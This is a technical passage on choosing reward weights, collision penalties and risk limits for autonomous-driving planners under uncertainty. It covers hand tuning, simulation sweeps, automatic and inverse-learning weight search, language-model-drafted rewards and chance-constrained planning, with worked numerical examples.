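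DESPOT also has a constant, λ, that needs adjusting when the rewards are rescaled. The planner subtracts λ points from a plan's estimated value for each decision point in the plan. Ye explains in *DESPOT* (2016) that this keeps the planner from overfitting, or choosing an elaborate plan that suits only the futures it happened to sample. If the rewards grow tenfold and λ stays the same, this protection becomes ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

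### Separating collision value from driving value

To separate collision penalties from everything else for their neural network, Cai and Hsu split the reward into a collision part R_c and a driving part R_s. For the action a* with the best total, the planner then records two values:

V_s(b) = R_s(b, a*) + γ · Σ p(z | b, a*) · V_s(b′)

V_c(b) = R_c(b, a*) + γ · Σ p(z | b, a*) · V_c(b′)

The two parts always add up to the ordinary value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Each part is often exactly zero, so the network also learns to predict whether each is zero before estimating its size.

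In an invented example, one plan has a driving value of −12 and a collision value of −30, and another has −35 and −2. The planner chooses the second because its total is −37, compared with −42 for the first. If any collision would happen at 3 metres per second, where the penalty is 9,500 points, the first plan's collision value corresponds to a collision risk of about 0.3%, which can't be calculated from the total alone.

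An engineer can't find the effect of a higher collision penalty just by multiplying V_c, because V_c was computed for the plan that was best under the old penalty. With a higher penalty, the planner might brake earlier and reduce the risk. The old plan's total value, recalculated with the multiplied V_c, is still a lower limit on the new best plan's value, since the new best plan must score at least as well as the old one under the new penalty.

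Learned collision values could also help with rare events. Cai and Hsu trained their network on 300,000 decisions, so a collision that one search missed may have appeared in another search of a similar situation. The network can therefore predict danger even when the current samples contain no collisions. But the planner keeps the predictions within limits calculated from those same samples. If the samples contain no collisions, the lower limit includes no collision penalty, and the planner raises any prediction below it to that limit.

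## How the weights are chosen: by hand, by sweeps in simulation and from data

A penalty's effect depends on the horizon, the time step and the number of samples, so designers can't set the weights on paper alone. Most run the planner, watch how it drives and adjust the weights by hand. Some sweep a weight through a range of values in simulation and plot the results. Others have a program search for weights that score well on some measure or reproduce recorded driving.

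### Trial and error

Hand tuning usually starts from a ranking of outcomes. The designer decides, for instance, that a collision is worse than not arriving and that not arriving is worse than arriving late, then gives these outcomes widely separated values. *REBA* (2026), a paper on online POMDP planning for navigation, uses a reward of +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −100 for an unsafe state when moving through three-dimensional space. The paper justifies these values by ranking safety first, followed by task completion, progress and efficiency. It also keeps them within the order of 100 so that the reinforcement learners in its comparison train stably, a reason unrelated to how bad an unsafe state is.

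The ranking holds only for single events, because step penalties accumulate. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a vehicle that never arrives receives discounted step penalties totalling 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, as much as the penalty for one unsafe state.

Designers often adjust their first guess one weight at a time. *A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making* (2024), on a tree-search planner for connected vehicles, varied either the goal weight or the collision weight while holding everything else constant, and settled on 30 for the goal and −50 for a collision. This procedure can confirm that each value is reasonable given the other, but it can't find a better pair in which both values differ.

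Eight of the research teams in the survey by Knox and colleagues described how they chose their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with how the system drove. One of these teams was Cai and colleagues, whose crowd-driving planner had the most cautious reward function in the survey.

Knox and colleagues object to tuning weights by trial and error because they think a designer should not change the definition of a task to help one particular solution. They also worry about overfitting. Weights that suit one algorithm in one test environment may work badly elsewhere, and any later comparison of algorithms on that reward favours the algorithm used for tuning. They accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the system drive changes the designer's mind about what good driving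 is.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward functions can be overfit to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. In their task, an agent in a small grid world should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They compared how well learners did with reward functions from a pool of 5,196 under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another.

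They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this task. 68% overfit the reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do the task as intended. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself and forgotten that the algorithm adds up the rewards. Someone designing a reward for driving makes the same mistake if they compare a 5-point step penalty with a 2,000-point collision penalty without counting the steps.

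A toy reinforcement learning task can't be used to estimate how often designers of POMDP planners fail, but the same mechanism applies to them. If a planner brakes late because its horizon is short, a designer may raise the collision penalty until the driving looks right. The new penalty then suits that horizon, and if a colleague later lengthens it, the car hesitates.

One remedy is to test the reward function without any solver. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an expert states preferences between sample runs, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the preferences implied by the reward function agree with the expert's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same coefficient both to guide manual tuning and as a loss function for learning a reward from preferences. The parked-car test of Knox and colleagues is a simple version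 that compares two trips, one of which is obviously better. Such checks find gross errors well but are less useful for deciding between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-million risk, because few people have stable preferences between the two.

### A sweep at a T-junction

Bouton and colleagues adjusted their weights more systematically. They tested their POMCP planner in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where a car came through the T-junction with a probability of 0.2 each second. The planner ran 2,000 tree queries for each decision. SUMO's drivers react to traffic, whereas the planner predicted that each car would hold either its speed or its acceleration constant. They left this mismatch in deliberately to see how well the planner worked when its predictions were wrong.

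One study varied the penalty for each step and recorded the collision rate and average crossing time. A higher step penalty makes the car cross sooner but collide more often, so the results form a trade-off curve. Varying the gap in a simple time-gap rule gave a second curve for comparison. On right turns, the planner clearly did better, with fewer collisions than the rule at the same crossing time.

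They then picked one conservative set of weights and a gap of 4.5 seconds, and ran 1,000 simulations of each policy on each turn.

| Turn | Policy | Average crossing time | Collisions | Crossed without crash or time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | POMCP | 10.65 s | 0% | 100% |
| Right | Time-gap rule | 10.73 s | 0% | 100% |
| Right | Random actions | 55.59 s | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Left | POMCP | 10.37 s | 0.2% | 99.0% |
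| Left | Time-gap rule | 10.77 s | 0% | 100% |
| Left | Random actions | 34.10 s | 75.7% | 0.1% |

At these settings the planner's advantage nearly disappeared. It grew again in heavier traffic, reaching 6.12 seconds per right turn at a density of 0.5.

The two left-turn collisions are weak evidence that the planner is more dangerous than the rule. If the two policies were equally dangerous, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both collisions happened under the planner. Bouton and colleagues also chose the rule's 4.5-second gap because it gave no collisions in 1,000 simulations. They report small fluctuations in the collision rate even at longer gaps, so another 1,000 runs of the rule might have included a crash.

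Even so, the left-turn result looks poor at the US Department of Transportation's official values. The 0.4 seconds saved per turn is worth about a third of a cent, while two crashes in 1,000 turns would cost an average of $19 per turn even if they only damaged property. The time saved could justify about one such crash in 2.7 million turns.

### A heavier penalty with more unsafe trips

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, swept a safety weight in a harder manoeuvre. A car on a four-lane freeway has to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane within 1,000 metres, among up to ten vehicles. The car can measure the other vehicles' positions but not how aggressive or polite their drivers are. The solver, POMCPOW, is a variant of POMCP for problems with continuous observations.

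The planner earns a reward of 1 for reaching the left lane in time. At every step it loses λ points if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, and another λ if any vehicle drops below 15 metres per second. The simulation's drivers always stop in time and the planner can't choose an action that leads to a crash, so the reward has no collision term. Sunberg and Kochenderfer rule out crashes because they expect a real car to have a separate crash-prevention system and because there is no good model of how drivers behave just before a crash.

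They tried λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, running 5,000 simulations at each value. Without discounting, at a λ of 0.5 the reward for reaching the lane offsets the penalties for two events. At a λ of 8, the planner would accept at most a 12.5% chance of one hard brake to be sure of reaching the lane.

The sweep covered several planners that made different assumptions about other drivers. One treated every driver as average and often reached the lane, but caused many unsafe situations. Another treated drivers' characters as random noise that it could never learn about, and reached the lane in at most 80% of trips. Compared with these two, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

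For two of the simpler planners, however, a λ of 2 produced more unsafe trips than a lighter penalty. This is probably because a heavier penalty makes the planner more careful, so it takes longer to reach the left lane and has more road on which something can go wrong. In an example with invented numbers, the heavier penalty cuts hard braking from 0.20 to 0.15 events per kilometre but lengthens the manoeuvre from 0.5 to 0.8 kilometres, so the expected number of events per trip rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found the same pattern in their data, with hard brakes per kilometre falling even where unsafe trips increased.

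A perfect planner would never behave like this on its own terms. Let J be a policy's expected goal reward and U its expected number of penalised events. Suppose policy 1 is best at a weight of λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger weight, λ₂. Then

J₁ − λ₁ · U₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁ · U₂

J₂ − λ₂ · U₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂ · U₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling J₁ and J₂ leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) · (U₁ − U₂) ≥ 0

so U₂ can't be larger than U₁. If unsafe events become more common as their penalty rises, the planner is predicting or searching badly, or the plotted measure differs from the penalised one. Both may have happened here. The two planners had inaccurate models of other drivers and so underestimated the danger of the extra distance. The plots also counted each unsafe trip once, while the reward penalised every unsafe step.

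If an engineer raises a penalty and sees more unsafe trips, it is better to check the predictions before concluding that the penalty is too high, and to record events per kilometre as well as per trip.

### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared entire curves, so they didn't need to decide which λ was right. Each curve approximates a planner's Pareto front, the set of policies that can't become safer without becoming less efficient, or more efficient without becoming less safe. If one planner's curve is better at most or all weights, that planner is better for most or all values someone might put on safety.

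Comparing two planners at a single weight can mislead. Suppose planner A reaches its goal in 90% of trips with 6% unsafe, and planner B in 80% with 3% unsafe. Either could be the better planner. A sweep might show that B, with a lighter penalty, reaches its goal in 94% of trips with the same 6% unsafe, which would make B better. The same weight can also have different effects in two planners with different search settings. A fair comparison therefore matches the planners' measured safety rather than their weights.

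A full set of curves took about 450,000 simulations, covering five weights, three mixes of driver types, five planners and a benchmark planner that knew every driver's character. The points are only approximately optimal, and there may be Pareto-optimal policies that no weight can select. If two curves cross, the designer still has to decide how much importance to give safety.

Sweeps that combine the results into one score can hide the trade-off between safety and speed. *Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the weights of a driving planner on a hard set of nuPlan scenes and found only a minor effect on performance. Removing whole terms reduced performance more, especially removing the progress term. The paper presents the small effect of the weights as a sign that the reward is robust. That may be right, but a combined score would also change little if lighter penalties made the car faster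 and less safe by amounts that cancelled out.

The choice of weights can have a large effect on outcomes. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) trained simulated road users with different weights on collisions, speed and reaching the goal. With equal weights, 18.4% of runs ended in a collision. Settings that favoured safety lowered this to 11–12%, and those that favoured the goal raised it to 22–24%. A scheme that changed the weights during an encounter had a collision rate of 8.3% and reached the goal in 81.2% of runs, compared with 71.2% for equal weights. No fixed setting matched it on either measure, so a sweep over fixed weights alone would have understated what was achievable.

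A Pareto front can also be computed from recorded driving. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored each moment of real automated driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 43 moments, 0.23% of the total, were Pareto-optimal. The paper proposes that vehicles tune themselves towards this front. But the moments come from different traffic situations, so the front doesn't show what changing the weights could achieve in any one of them. A car on an open road scores better on all three measures than one in a queue, and no choice of weights would have let the car in the queue drive like the one on the open road.

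### How many simulations a small collision rate needs

The 3/p rule for sampling rare collisions also applies to testing. To claim with 95% confidence that a planner's collision rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p runs in a row without a collision.

| Collision rate to rule out | Collision-free simulations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
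| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Bouton and colleagues had no collisions in 1,000 right turns, which therefore rules out only collision rates above 0.3%. Their two collisions in 1,000 left turns are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.63%. It would take about 8 million collision-free runs to show that a left turn meets the one-in-2.7-million collision rate that its time saving could justify. Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner needed about six seconds of computing for one roundabout crossing. At that speed, 8 million runs would take a single laptop a year and a half.

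Comparing the collision rates of two sets of weights takes more runs than bounding the rate for one. A tester needs about 23,500 runs of each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 0.2% and 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level. Hard braking is much more frequent, so it is an attractive substitute. At an unsafe rate of 10%, the 5,000 runs that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used for each point give a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. Using hard braking this way assumes that settings which reduce it also reduce crashes.

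A sweep can favor weights that did well by chance. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true collision rate of 0.2%, and the designer runs each 1,000 times. Each setting has a 13.5% chance of showing no collisions, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 94%. The designer might then choose that setting even though it is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen weights again on new simulations, and reporting only the new result, removes this bias from the reported collision rate.

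All of these numbers measure performance in the simulator. A planner could complete a million runs without a collision against simulated drivers who always give way and still collide often on a real road.

### Automatic search and the measure it optimises

An automatic search for weights needs two functions. The planner maximises a reward with weights θ, and the search adjusts θ to improve an outer measure of how well the resulting policy drives. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the reward as R(θ) and the outer measure as G, which it describes as a human-interpretable measure of trajectory quality.

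If G already measures what the designer wants, a perfect planner should use it directly as its reward. But a planner with a short horizon or few samples may score better on G with a somewhat different reward, for instance one with an added progress term. Automatic tuning is well justified when it compensates for the solver's limits in this way. It can't determine how many seconds of delay should count as much as a collision, because G already fixes that ratio.

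Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each trial is slow. *PRISM* (2026) applies it to the cost weights of a planner for two-armed robots:

1. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any weights w, the model gives a predicted cost and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
2. It picks the weights with the highest expected improvement, E[max(0, J_best − J(w))], where J_best is the lowest cost found so far and J(w) is the uncertain cost of w. This favours weights that the model expects to do well and weights that it knows little about.
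3. It runs the planner through a full episode with those weights and adds up a cost for each step and a final cost for failing at the task.
4. It adds the result to the data and repeats. At the end it returns the weights with the lowest cost observed.

*Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) describes tuning a path-following controller's gains over 32 laps of several minutes each. The first lap used manual settings, and lap 31 was the best. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes an older driving example that tuned 15 parameters for following a set path. The tuning began with 30 widely spread settings, averaged ten episodes for each, and judged settings by their error in position and speed.

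Such small numbers work for path-following because every lap yields an error to measure. But a setting that crashes once in 1,000 runs would show no crashes in 99% of ten-episode tests, so the search would usually score it on speed alone. A search over collision penalties needs many more runs per setting, a more frequent event to measure in place of collisions, such as near misses, or simulations that oversample dangerous events.

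Evolutionary search draws a batch of weight settings around its current best guess, tests them, and moves towards those that did better. *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing* (2026) uses it because the cost of a complete drive can jump as the weights change, or be available only from simulation, so there may be no gradient to use. The paper doesn't claim that its method beats Bayesian optimisation. It notes that running the trials can take far more computing than the search algorithm, which suggests that the number and quality of the simulations matter more than the choice of algorithm.

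Even random search can work. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, used it to tune the cost weights and clearance margins of 16 textbook driving planners. These planners use a single forecast for each road user, so they are not POMDP planners. He tuned them once for nuPlan, on 84 scenarios, with the benchmark's own score as the objective. For nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, he used 120 scenes and minimised the sum of the average distance from the human driver's path and the average collision rate.

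If the collision rate enters that sum as a percentage, as in Look's results, one extra collision per 100 cases counts as much as straying one metre further from the human's path. The definition of a collision also affects the total. Look compared his planners with the learned planner inside UniAD, a neural driving system, under two published sets of metrics. Adding up his figures for the validation scenes gives the following totals, where lower is better.

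| Metric | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse collision test, error at fixed times | 0.735 + 0.753 = 1.49 | 0.947 + 0.277 = 1.22 |
| Exact collision test, averaged error | 0.430 + 0.137 = 0.57 | 0.648 + 0.534 = 1.18 |

Which weights score best depends on the metric. Most of the extra collisions under the coarse test came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test put it in the wrong place. A search that used the coarse test would have partly optimised the weights to avoid collisions that never happened.

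Look then moved the nuScenes weights unchanged to HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, and the best reached 41.8 points against its 32.0. But with their tuned weights, the planners that searched only over speed along a fixed path barely accelerated from the starting speed of 1 metre per second and completed little of the route. The nuScenes tuning could not have exposed this problem, because in nuScenes the car's plan never changes where the car goes next.

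Benchmark scores can also reward a car for not driving. According to *CaRL* (2025), the nuPlan score includes a sum of route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2. A car that doesn't drive gets full marks for the last three, which is 11 of the 16 points before multiplicative penalties. *CaRL* reports that reinforcement learners trained on this kind of reward can get stuck in a policy of not driving. The parked-car test for reward functions is therefore also worth running on any such score used to tune a planner.

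### Learning weights from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The usual version for planners assumes that people mostly choose good options and sometimes choose worse ones. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) has the planner generate a set of candidate motions and finds the candidate closest to what the driver actually did. Each candidate i has a list of features fᵢ, and the model gives the probability that the driver picks it:

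P(i | w) = exp(−w · fᵢ) / Σ exp(−w · fⱼ)

The sum runs over all candidates. The method fits non-negative weights w that make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a small penalty of 0.001 · ‖w‖² on large weights. Larger weights describe a driver who chooses more consistently.

Suppose a driver can wait two seconds or squeeze past a pedestrian, and waits 73% of the time. Under the model, the weight on squeezing past must exceed twice the weight on a second of delay by about 1. Weights of 2 and 0.5 fit, and so do 3 and 1. The first pair makes squeezing past as bad as four seconds of delay, and the second makes it as bad as three. Observing more varied choices narrows the range of possible weights, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the general problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour.

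The collision weight is the hardest to learn from recorded driving. Good drivers almost never crash, so every recorded choice avoids the candidates that end in a collision. Raising the collision weight makes those choices more probable, and only the penalty on large weights stops it from growing without limit. The fitted value therefore depends on the strength of that penalty, set here to 0.001, and is a poor measure of how people weigh risk against time. Near misses and following distances are more useful data because drivers trade them against delay.

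Learned weights can still reproduce a driving style better than hand-tuned ones. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) fitted the reward of a general-purpose driving planner to human drives. The resulting trajectories were closer to the human ones than those from an expert's hand-tuned reward. The reward was both fitted and tested for similarity to human driving, so the result doesn't establish that the car drove more safely. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a comparable system for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The system tunes the reward offline from expert drives, then uses it on the road to rank candidate trajectories. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) works without a probability model, adjusting a lane-following planner's cost weights until its path matches a limited number of recorded demonstrations.

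*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the closest of these studies to POMDP planning, used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes POMCP. The learned rewards performed as well as a hand-designed one or better. However, the expert trajectories came from an existing planner, so the study shows only that the method can recover the preferences of a planner, which are more consistent than those of human drivers.

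The fitted weights also depend on how the method assumes drivers react to one another. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) fitted weights to recorded merging traffic, starting from 15 random points. When the model fixed in advance which driver leads and which follows, fits to the same recordings produced two groups of weights for one of the cars, one favouring safety and the other progress. A model that also inferred how far ahead each driver reasons about the other explained the data better.

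A person can also correct the vehicle instead of demonstrating a whole drive. *QuickLAP* (2025) learns preferences from physical corrections and spoken or written comments in a driving simulator. It compares the learned weights with "ground truth" weights, such as 50 for cars, 40 for traffic cones and 5 for speed. This is a sound way to test whether the learning works, but the researchers chose the ground-truth weights by hand.

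### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) starts from the designer's own reward function and treats it as a clue. The designer chose weights w̃ while thinking about certain test environments M̃, and the true weights w* may differ in ways that those environments never revealed. By Bayes' rule,

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

The first factor on the right is high when the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environments scores well under w*. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and forgot to specify that it should slow down on wet roads. Clear-weather tests can't distinguish a reward that accounts for wet roads from one that doesn't, so both stay probable. The car can then treat its reward function as unreliable on wet roads and avoid plans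 whose value is uncertain.

The same reasoning applies to a collision penalty. If a designer chose a penalty of 2,000 points by tuning the planner at a quiet junction, any penalty from 1,000 to a million points may have produced the same safe driving there. The choice of 2,000 would then support every value in that range equally. At a busy junction, those values would lead to very different decisions, and a cautious planner would use the higher ones or ask for guidance.

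*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a procedure that looks for new environments in which the current reward may be wrong and asks the designer to revise it. In the driving experiment, the car planned ten steps ahead, and the procedure ran for nine rounds. The experiment measured relative regret in new driving environments, meaning how far the car's plans fell short of the best possible score, scaled by the range of scores in each environment. A program that made random errors took the designer's place, so the experiment doesn't show how well real engineers would respond.

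### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now propose weights or write whole reward functions. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a driving planner's current weights, a description of the scene and a request from the user. It outputs a restatement of the intended behaviour, then a whole number from 0 to 10 for each weight, values for some further parameters, and a non-technical explanation of the changes. This is convenient for adjusting driving style, but nonzero weights can differ by at most a factor of ten. At official prices, even a crash that only damages property costs about a million times as much as a second's delay. The rest of that ratio must come from the formulas behind the weights, which a person still has to write.

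*DriveMind* (2025) describes another system, Revolve, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions in Python, a program scores them against an outer measure, driving that people have annotated, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best. *DriveMind* warns that the code can be invalid or fit the small set of examples too closely, and that in a later version, which labels its own driving, errors in the labels can feed back into the reward. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) studies groups of vehicles driving in convoy. After each round of training, its method shows the language model the curves of the reward and of a separate objective, and asks it to add a term, simplify the function or try a different idea. This is a faster form of trial and error, and Booth and colleagues' findings on overfitting apply to it equally.

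Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, let pretrained models compute the reward themselves. They argue that "drive safely" is too vague for such models, whereas a collision is easy to picture. At each step, their system therefore compares the current scene with the phrase "a collision is happening":

r = 1 − similarity(scene, phrase)

Ye and colleagues formulate driving as a POMDP but train a policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated highway, then test it in denser traffic with more lanes. The reward is based on the similarity between two scenes, one of which can be given as an image, a video or a text. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between a model's encodings of the two. The reward has no separate term for progress or delay, so how much time the car gives up for safety depends on how the model encodes the scenes.

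Calling a pretrained model to compute the reward at every simulated step would probably be too slow for an online POMDP planner. A planner that simulates 500 futures of 20 steps each would have to call the model 10,000 times per decision, and it makes several decisions a second. If a language model instead writes the reward code in advance, the planner can evaluate it as quickly as code written by a person.

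## Limits on collision risk in place of a penalty

Enough saved time can outweigh a collision penalty of any size. The main alternative is to take collisions out of the reward and have the designer set a maximum collision probability, such as 0.1% per junction. The planner then looks for the fastest and most comfortable plan within that limit.

### Two ways to write the limit

A constrained POMDP keeps the reward R and adds a separate cost C with a limit ĉ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, write the problem as

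maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · R ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · C ] ≤ ĉ

If C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, this limits the expected number of collisions, with later ones discounted. A chance-constrained POMDP instead limits the probability that any collision happens. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, write this as

P(collision at any step up to the horizon | b, π) ≤ Δ

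The left-hand side is the execution risk of policy π. The two limits agree if a collision ends the run and the planner doesn't discount. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision 20 steps ahead counts as 0.36 of a collision, so the constrained POMDP allows nearly three times as much risk there. If the run continues after a crash and two vehicles overlap for five steps, one crash counts as five. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the expected number of violations as a conservative substitute for the probability of at least one violation. The probability can't exceed the expected number, so a plan that keeps the expected number within the limit also keeps the probability within it.

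A tree search can compute execution risk backwards from the end of the plan. If r(b) is the collision probability at the current step, then

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σ p(z | b, a) · er(b′)

where the sum covers only futures without a collision so far. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) gives a recursion of this kind for planning with fully observed states. Two steps with risks of 0.4% and 0.3% have a combined risk of 0.699%, slightly less than their sum because the car can reach the second step only if it survives the first.

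The designer must also decide what the limit covers. A limit on the whole plan applies to the average risk over everything the car might observe. Suppose a plan carries no risk if an oncoming driver yields and a 1.4% risk if he doesn't, and both are equally likely. The plan meets a 0.7% limit overall, but the same limit applied at each decision point would reject it.

### How a solver turns the limit into a penalty

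Solvers often move the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. If V_R is the expected reward of a policy and V_C its expected cost, the objective becomes

V_R − λ · (V_C − ĉ)

For a fixed λ, the term λ · ĉ is a constant and can't affect the choice of policy. What remains is an ordinary POMDP with the reward R − λ · C, so λ is a collision penalty. The solver finds its size by repeating three steps:

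1. It plans with the current λ.
2. It estimates the plan's expected cost, V_C.
3. It replaces λ with λ + α · (V_C − ĉ), where α is a step size, and keeps λ at or above zero.

The penalty rises when the plan is too risky and falls when it is more cautious than the limit requires. Lee and colleagues adjust the penalty λ this way during POMCP's search and prove that λ approaches the right value as the number of simulations grows. An online planner has to stop long before λ converges. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that methods of this kind need infinite search time to guarantee that a plan meets the risk limit.

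A single λ can also be wrong for parts of the tree. The planner may need a heavy penalty while another driver's intention is unclear and a lighter one after that driver has stopped. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) therefore gives each history in the tree its own λ, which starts at the parent's value and adapts to constraint violations in the futures that follow that history.

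*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures how much a cost limit reduces reward in a small grid world. The constrained policy earned a reward of 3.43 at a cost of 0.68, just under the limit of 0.69. Without the limit, the reward rose to 3.90 and the cost to 1.30. A policy that met the limit and could see the true state earned 4.16, so in this task seeing the true state raised the reward more than removing the limit did.

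### Waiting, creeping and going

Suppose a car at a junction has three options. The last three columns give each option's total expected loss, in seconds, when a collision counts as much as 1,000, 1,600 or 2,000 seconds of delay.

| Option | Delay | Collision risk | Penalty 1,000 s | Penalty 1,600 s | Penalty 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 s | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Creep forward | 12 s | 0.6% | 18 | 21.6 | 24 |
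| Go | 4 s | 1% | 14 | 20 | 24 |

No collision penalty makes the planner choose creeping. Creeping beats waiting only if the penalty is below 8/0.006, or about 1,333 seconds, and beats going only if the penalty is above 8/0.004, or 2,000 seconds. The planner goes if the penalty is below 1,600 seconds and waits if it is above that.

A limit of 0.7% rules out going. Of the two options left, creeping is faster, so a planner that must pick one fixed option creeps.

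A planner that can choose at random can reduce the average delay. If it goes with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.3, the collision risk is 0.7 × 1% = 0.7%, and the average delay is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 seconds, compared with 12 for creeping. Going with probability 0.6 and waiting with probability 0.4 carries the same 0.6% risk as creeping, with an average delay of 10.4 seconds.

This is also why no penalty makes the planner choose creeping. On a graph of delay against risk, random mixes of waiting and going form a straight line between the two, and creeping lies on the slower side of it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that a weighted sum can't find such points, even when no single fixed option is better on both measures. If creeping had a 0.4% risk instead, it would lie on the other side of the line, and the planner would choose it at any penalty between 1,333 and 2,000 seconds.

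The multiplier method has the same difficulty. When λ is above 1,600, the planner waits, which is safer than the limit requires, so the method lowers λ. Once λ is below 1,600, the planner goes, which is too risky, so the method raises it. Lee and colleagues therefore finish the search by calculating the probability of choosing each of the actions that score equally well. With one limit, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one situation.

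### Whether a car should choose at random

The argument for randomising is that a fleet crossing thousands of junctions would save time while keeping its average risk within the limit. But in 70% of the crossings in the example, the car would knowingly take a 1% risk under a stated limit of 0.7%. A pedestrian hit in one of those crossings could reasonably ask why a random draw put her at more risk than the limit allows. Recording each draw would help investigators reconstruct the crash, but it wouldn't justify the extra risk to her. Randomising would also make the car harder for other road users to predict.

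Replanning adds a problem, because a car that drew a new action four times a second would set off within one second in 99% of crossings. Lee and colleagues prevent this by updating the remaining limit after each action. In the example, without discounting, their rule lowers the limit to zero after the car draws "wait" and raises it to 1% after it draws "go".

Huang and colleagues avoid the issue by requiring a policy with no random choices. In the example, this adds 3.2 seconds per crossing. The delay is reasonable on a public road because every crossing then stays within the stated limit.

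### A risk limit in simulated traffic

Huang and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The planner estimates what manoeuvre each of the other cars is making and removes any search branch whose risk of a near collision exceeds the limit. The team ran 1,000 trials of each planner in each scenario.

| Scenario | Planner | Trials without a near collision | Average time |
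|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Assumes yielding and driving on are equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Left turn | Assumes the other car will yield | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Left turn | 0.1% limit | 100% | 8.64 s |
| Lane change | Conservative | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Lane change | 0.1% limit | 100% | 24.67 s |
| Lane change | 1% limit | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

Raising the risk limit in the lane-change scenario saved about 1.5 seconds per trial and produced two near collisions in 1,000 trials, or one for every 740 seconds saved. In the left turn, high limits led to more failures because the planner sometimes acted on a wrong estimate of the other driver's intention.

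These trials can't confirm the 0.1% limit, since 1,000 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%. The planner also treated any predicted event with a probability below 0.01% as impossible, though the probabilities of ten such events could add up to almost the limit. It planned only two manoeuvres ahead, which took 0.19 seconds with three other cars, and it was given every car's exact position.

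*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a choice of manoeuvre with a limit on collision risk over several steps. It discards unlikely sequences of manoeuvres by other vehicles, so the limit applies only to the sequences that remain.

### Settling safety before speed

A designer can also rank the objectives. With a strict (lexicographic) ranking, the planner first finds the safest actions and uses speed only to break ties. In the junction example, it would always wait, even if going carried a one-in-a-billion risk of collision.

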